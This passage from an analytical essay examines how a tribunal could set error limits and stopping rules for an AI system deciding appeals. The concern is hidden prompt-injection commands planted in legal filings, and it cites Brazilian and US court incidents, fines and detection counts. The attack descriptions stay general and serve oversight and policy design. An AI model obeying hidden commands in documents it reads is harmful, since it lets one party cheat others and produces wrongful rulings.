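The range also matters when the tribunal considers adding another safeguard. British safety regulation requires risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable". Feakins and colleagues explain that a risk owner may stop when the cost of a further reduction would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a £150,000 safeguard would catch another 25% of successful attacks. It would prevent five wrongful outcomes a year on the low estimate, at £30,000 each, and 1,800 on the high estimate, at about £83 each. The tribunal can't tell whether the safeguard is worth the money until it knows more about the attackers.

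### Why nobody can fix the inputs in advance

The best count so far comes from Brazil's Superior Court of Justice, which scanned almost 6 million documents for hidden commands, according to Veja's *STJ encontra comandos ocultos em pelo menos 40 peças processuais*. The software flagged 116, and people confirmed 40 of them, or about one in every 150,000 documents scanned. At that rate, the invented tribunal would receive a hidden command roughly once every four years, compared with 400 a year at the 1% rate reported for résumés.

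The Brazilian figure is probably too low for this purpose because it counts documents, and a case can contain many. It also leaves out rewording and any hidden commands the scan missed. But it is a real count from a court, and it suggests that 1% isn't a safe minimum either.

A rate measured this year may not hold next year, because people copy a trick that works. Suppose ten appellants use a trick in its first month and the number of new users doubles every month. If the tribunal notices after three months, 70 people will have used it, compared with 630 if it notices after six. The share of appeals attacked therefore depends on how often attacks succeed, and the assessor can't estimate one while holding the other constant.

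Reports can accumulate quickly, as they did in Brazil. The fine in Parauapebas came in early May 2026. *A tentativa 'invisível' de manipular a Justiça com IA que preocupa tribunais* (Tavares, 2026) described further incidents in São Paulo, Minas Gerais and Paraíba within weeks. In Minas Gerais, a judge fined a lawyer R$8,100 after the opposing bank's lawyers found a hidden command on all 20 pages of an appeal. By September the Supreme Court had its first case. *Zanin e Moraes votam para multar advogado em primeiro caso* (Macia, 2026) reported that the lawyer admitted the tactic and said anguish had driven him to it. On 1 October, *Moraes multa advogado do 8 de janeiro por uso de prompt injection* (Maia, 2026) reported a R$5,000 fine for a lawyer defending someone accused over the attacks of 8 January 2023.

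Some of this increase reflects courts looking harder. The São Paulo petition dated from 2025, before the publicity, but the court didn't find its hidden text until May 2026. Attacks may therefore be spreading less than the increase suggests, because courts may be catching a larger share of old ones.

Fines and repairs can have the opposite effect, but neither does so reliably. A lawyer who reads about a R$84,000 fine may decide against hidden text, and an engineer can block a trick once the tribunal knows about it. But Elliott went on hiding messages after the Connecticut judge warned him, and The Insider's *Житель Коннектикута (США) спрятал в судебных документах невидимые инструкции для ИИ* reported that the judge expected the practice to spread, as invented citations had. Fines may also lead people to switch from hidden text to rewording, which breaks no obvious rule. The share attacked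 could then fall while the share uncaught rises.

Reliability engineers have worked on parts of this problem. Bishop and Povyakalo, in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, calculate what testing can still show when the mix of test cases differs from the mix in real use. Salako and Zhao (2022) include in their bound the assessor's doubts about whether the tests are independent, and apply the method to a safety system in a nuclear plant. An assessor should use such corrections. But once someone finds a way to manipulate an AI that decides disputes, cases that exploit it can become more common, which doesn't happen with the events that trigger a reactor's safety system.

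### Why a standard of proof doesn't give a failure rate

The standards of proof familiar to judges, such as "beyond reasonable doubt" and "more likely than not", are poorly suited to setting the limit on a system's failure rate. They govern how convinced a decision-maker must be of one claim, such as that this appellant should have noticed the overpayment, while a failure rate measures how often a policy produces wrong results over many cases.

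Suppose a tribunal upholds a demand whenever the agency is more likely than not to be right. The tribunal applies this standard correctly if it upholds every demand in 1,000 appeals where the evidence makes the agency 99% likely to be right, and in another 1,000 where the agency is 60% likely to be right. It will get about 10 of the first group wrong and about 400 of the second.

A stricter standard doesn't solve the problem. The 18th-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer, and many lawyers have taken this to mean that jurors should be at least 91% certain before they convict. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (1996) shows that this threshold can produce any ratio of errors, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries can tell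 the guilty from the innocent. If 1,000 defendants are each 92% likely to be guilty, juries that follow the rule convict them all, including about 80 innocent people, and no guilty person escapes.

Lawyers don't agree on the numbers either. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) cite many studies in which both lawyers and laypeople understood "reasonable doubt" in very different ways. Cheng (2013), in *Reconceptualizing the Burden of Proof*, argues that "more likely than not" is a comparison of how probable each side's account is, not a threshold of one half.

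A standard of proof is also a policy. In *Santosky v. Kramer* (1982), the US Supreme Court said that courts must set it in advance, based on cases in general. But the policy determines how sure a court must be in each case, and the number of errors still depends on which cases come before it.

Legal phrases such as "more likely than not" can express confidence in a claim about a failure rate. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues emphasise in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* that an assessor can rarely be certain that a claim about reliability is true. The assessor therefore needs two numbers, the failure rate and the confidence in it. A court could ask whether wrongful outcomes will more likely than not stay below 400 a year, but someone still has to choose that limit.

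A small chance that a system's failure rate is much higher than estimated can account for most of its expected failures. Strigini (2025) considers someone who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million uses but allows a 10% chance that it fails once in 100. The expected rate is about one in 1,000, almost all of it due to that 10% chance. Suppose the tribunal's assessor is 90% sure of the low estimate of 10 wrongful outcomes and gives the high estimate of 6,480 a 10% chance. The expected number is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 6,480, or 657. The system meets the limit of 400 on any ordinary reading of "more likely than not", even though the expected number is well above that limit.

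### Excluding the risk entirely

Some people would refuse any system that a party could manipulate. The best argument for this rule is that a manipulated ruling is worse than an ordinary mistake, because someone caused it on purpose. A court that accepts 400 such rulings a year has decided in advance to let some parties cheat others. An absolute rule is also harder to weaken than a numerical limit, because a court that has bought a system and lost half its judges can easily raise the limit from 400 to 800.

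Safety engineers also try to remove a hazard before trying to reduce it. The tribunal could remove the hazard by replacing statements with yes-or-no questions, or by keeping the final decision with a judge, as the English judiciary's position statement requires.

The objection is that no decision-maker that reads free text can meet the rule, including human judges. If a court refuses the system, it still has the errors its judges make. The rule therefore works better as a ban on certain uses than as a test a supplier might pass.

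### Doing better than the present system

Another rule would allow the system if it makes fewer errors than the people it replaces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists comparative arguments as a recognised type, so an assurance case can take this form. The best argument for this rule is that during the wait for perfect evidence, human judges keep making more errors than the system would, about 800 more a year at the invented tribunal.

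Those 800 errors are 2% of 40,000 appeals, so the rule also sets a limit of 0.02. The share of appeals attacked, multiplied by the share of attacks that succeed and the share of successful attacks that go uncaught, must be less than that. The product is exactly 0.02 if 10% of appeals are attacked, 40% of the attacks succeed and half of those go uncaught. Of the two estimates, only the low one is within the limit.

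However, the total number of errors can hide who suffers from them. Suppose judges wrongly make 1,000 people repay and wrongly excuse another 1,000, while the system wrongly makes 1,100 repay and excuses 100. Total errors fall from 2,000 to 1,200, but 100 more people pay money they don't owe. The rule is also lenient wherever the present system is bad. Nobody has good figures for how often people manipulate human judges, so the human side of the comparison is partly a guess.

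### Matching the proof to the stakes

A proportionate rule asks for more evidence when a wrong decision does more harm or is harder to reverse. Canada already applies such a rule to automated decisions in government departments. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to publish an impact assessment before using a system. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns each system one of four impact levels, based partly on how long a decision lasts and whether it can be reversed. Each level has its own safeguards, and adopting them doesn't lower the level, so a supplier can't get a serious decision treated as minor by adding a good filter. Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review at the three higher levels.

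The best argument for this rule is that gathering evidence takes money and judges' time. If every system needed the same proof, courts would either test software for parking cases more than necessary or do too little testing of software for cases that could send someone to prison.

Its main weakness is that someone has to grade the stakes, and the body that wants the system will be tempted to grade them low. Broad categories also hide individual harm. A £60 fine is trivial to most drivers but not to one who then can't pay her rent. Small harms can also add up, as 6,480 wrongful fines of £60 cost drivers almost £390,000.

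### Four kinds of case

The table applies the three rules to systems that would decide cases without a judge. The entries are judgments and depend on local law.

| Type of case | Exclude the risk | Do better than people | Match proof to stakes | Who carries the burden | What withdraws permission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parking fine | Refuse, unless a short form replaces free text | Allow if total errors fall under attack | Allow after a basic attack test, with quick refunds | The parking authority; a driver gets a human decision on request | Audited errors exceed the old human rate, or refunds stop arriving on time |
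| Benefit appeal | Refuse | Allow only if fewer people wrongly have to repay | Allow for routine appeals after independent adaptive tests, with no collection while a challenge is open | The tribunal, with access to the supplier's results | The monthly audit exceeds its limit, or a working trick has no repair |
| Asylum claim | Refuse | Hard to apply, because courts seldom learn what happened to people they wrongly refused | Refuse; a person decides, and software may organise the file | The government, even for software that only assists | A harmless change to a file alters what the software tells the official |
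| Pre-trial detention | Refuse | Promising figures from bail data, but not from records written to influence a model | No automatic detention; automatic release at most for minor charges | The state, which must justify each detention without the model's score | Released people miss court or reoffend more often than under judges, or an edited record changes an outcome |

For parking fines, the proportionate rule makes the most sense. An authority can refund a mistaken £60 fine with interest, and a driver who can ask for a person to decide the case doesn't need to prove that the software failed. The authority should still publish its error rate, because few people will spend a morning disputing £60.

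Benefit appeals are the hardest cases to classify as reversible or irreversible. The tribunal can repay money later, but a family may have gone without food or heating in the meantime. Pausing collection makes the decision more reversible, so the tribunal can accept somewhat weaker evidence that the AI is robust. But the pause also gives people a reason to bring hopeless challenges, so it needs a time limit.

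A wrongly refused asylum seeker may be sent back to the people she fled, and a later ruling can't undo the harm. A court could try to limit this danger by letting the system grant claims but never refuse them. Like the tribunal's stricter threshold for upholding demands, this would protect honest people but wouldn't stop those who cheat. It would be better for a person to decide whether to grant or refuse each claim.

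Detaining a harmless defendant does grave harm, but so can releasing someone who then hurts another person. For criminal trials, *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice* (2008) proposes comparing an innocent person's risk of being falsely convicted with their risk of becoming the victim of someone wrongly acquitted. This could be adapted to bail by comparing a harmless defendant's risk of being jailed with everyone else's risk of being harmed by people released by mistake. The comparison is more informative than a single error rate, though it doesn't settle how much weight each risk deserves.

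In all four, the burden falls on the body that wants to use the system. That body chose the system, can demand the supplier's records and can stop using it. Canada does much the same. According to the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive* (2024), the senior official in charge of a programme is responsible for completing the assessment before use.

### What would withdraw permission

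The tribunal should write its stopping rule before launch, when nobody yet has a reason to defend the system. Suppose judges re-decide 250 random appeals a month without seeing the system's rulings, and the tribunal suspends the system if six or more of its rulings are found to be wrong because of manipulation or a missed exception. The rule would trigger in about 4% of months if the true rate of such errors were exactly 1%, the limit in the main claim, and in about 99% of months if it were 5%. The audit would take up the time of seven or eight of the tribunal's 100 judges.

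Even with a good audit, the system would produce about 540 wrongful outcomes at the high estimate in the month before the tribunal stopped it, so the tribunal also needs the power to reopen those cases. If somebody demonstrates a trick that works, the tribunal should stop the system without waiting for the audit. It should also suspend permission when the model, its instructions or the law changes, until it has repeated the tests that the change affects. Canada's directive similarly requires departments to update an assessment on a schedule and whenever a system's function or scope changes.

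A record without failures would justify some extra confidence. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) calculate that if an assessor is already 95% confident that a system has practically no critical faults, a period without failures makes it likely that a further period ten times as long will also have none. The tribunal can't use this result, because its testers won 15 of 300 appeals and so have already found faults. A year without known manipulation might mean only that no adviser had looked for a way to manipulate the system.

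Running the system alongside judges for a trial year, with no effect on outcomes, would reveal ordinary errors and unusual cases but little about attacks, since nobody gains by manipulating a ruling that doesn't count. The tribunal would do better to start by letting the system make a small number of real rulings, have a judge re-decide every one, and expand only if the results stay within the limit. It must also keep enough judges to take back all 40,000 appeals, because if it lets judges go to save money, switching the system off will be very hard.
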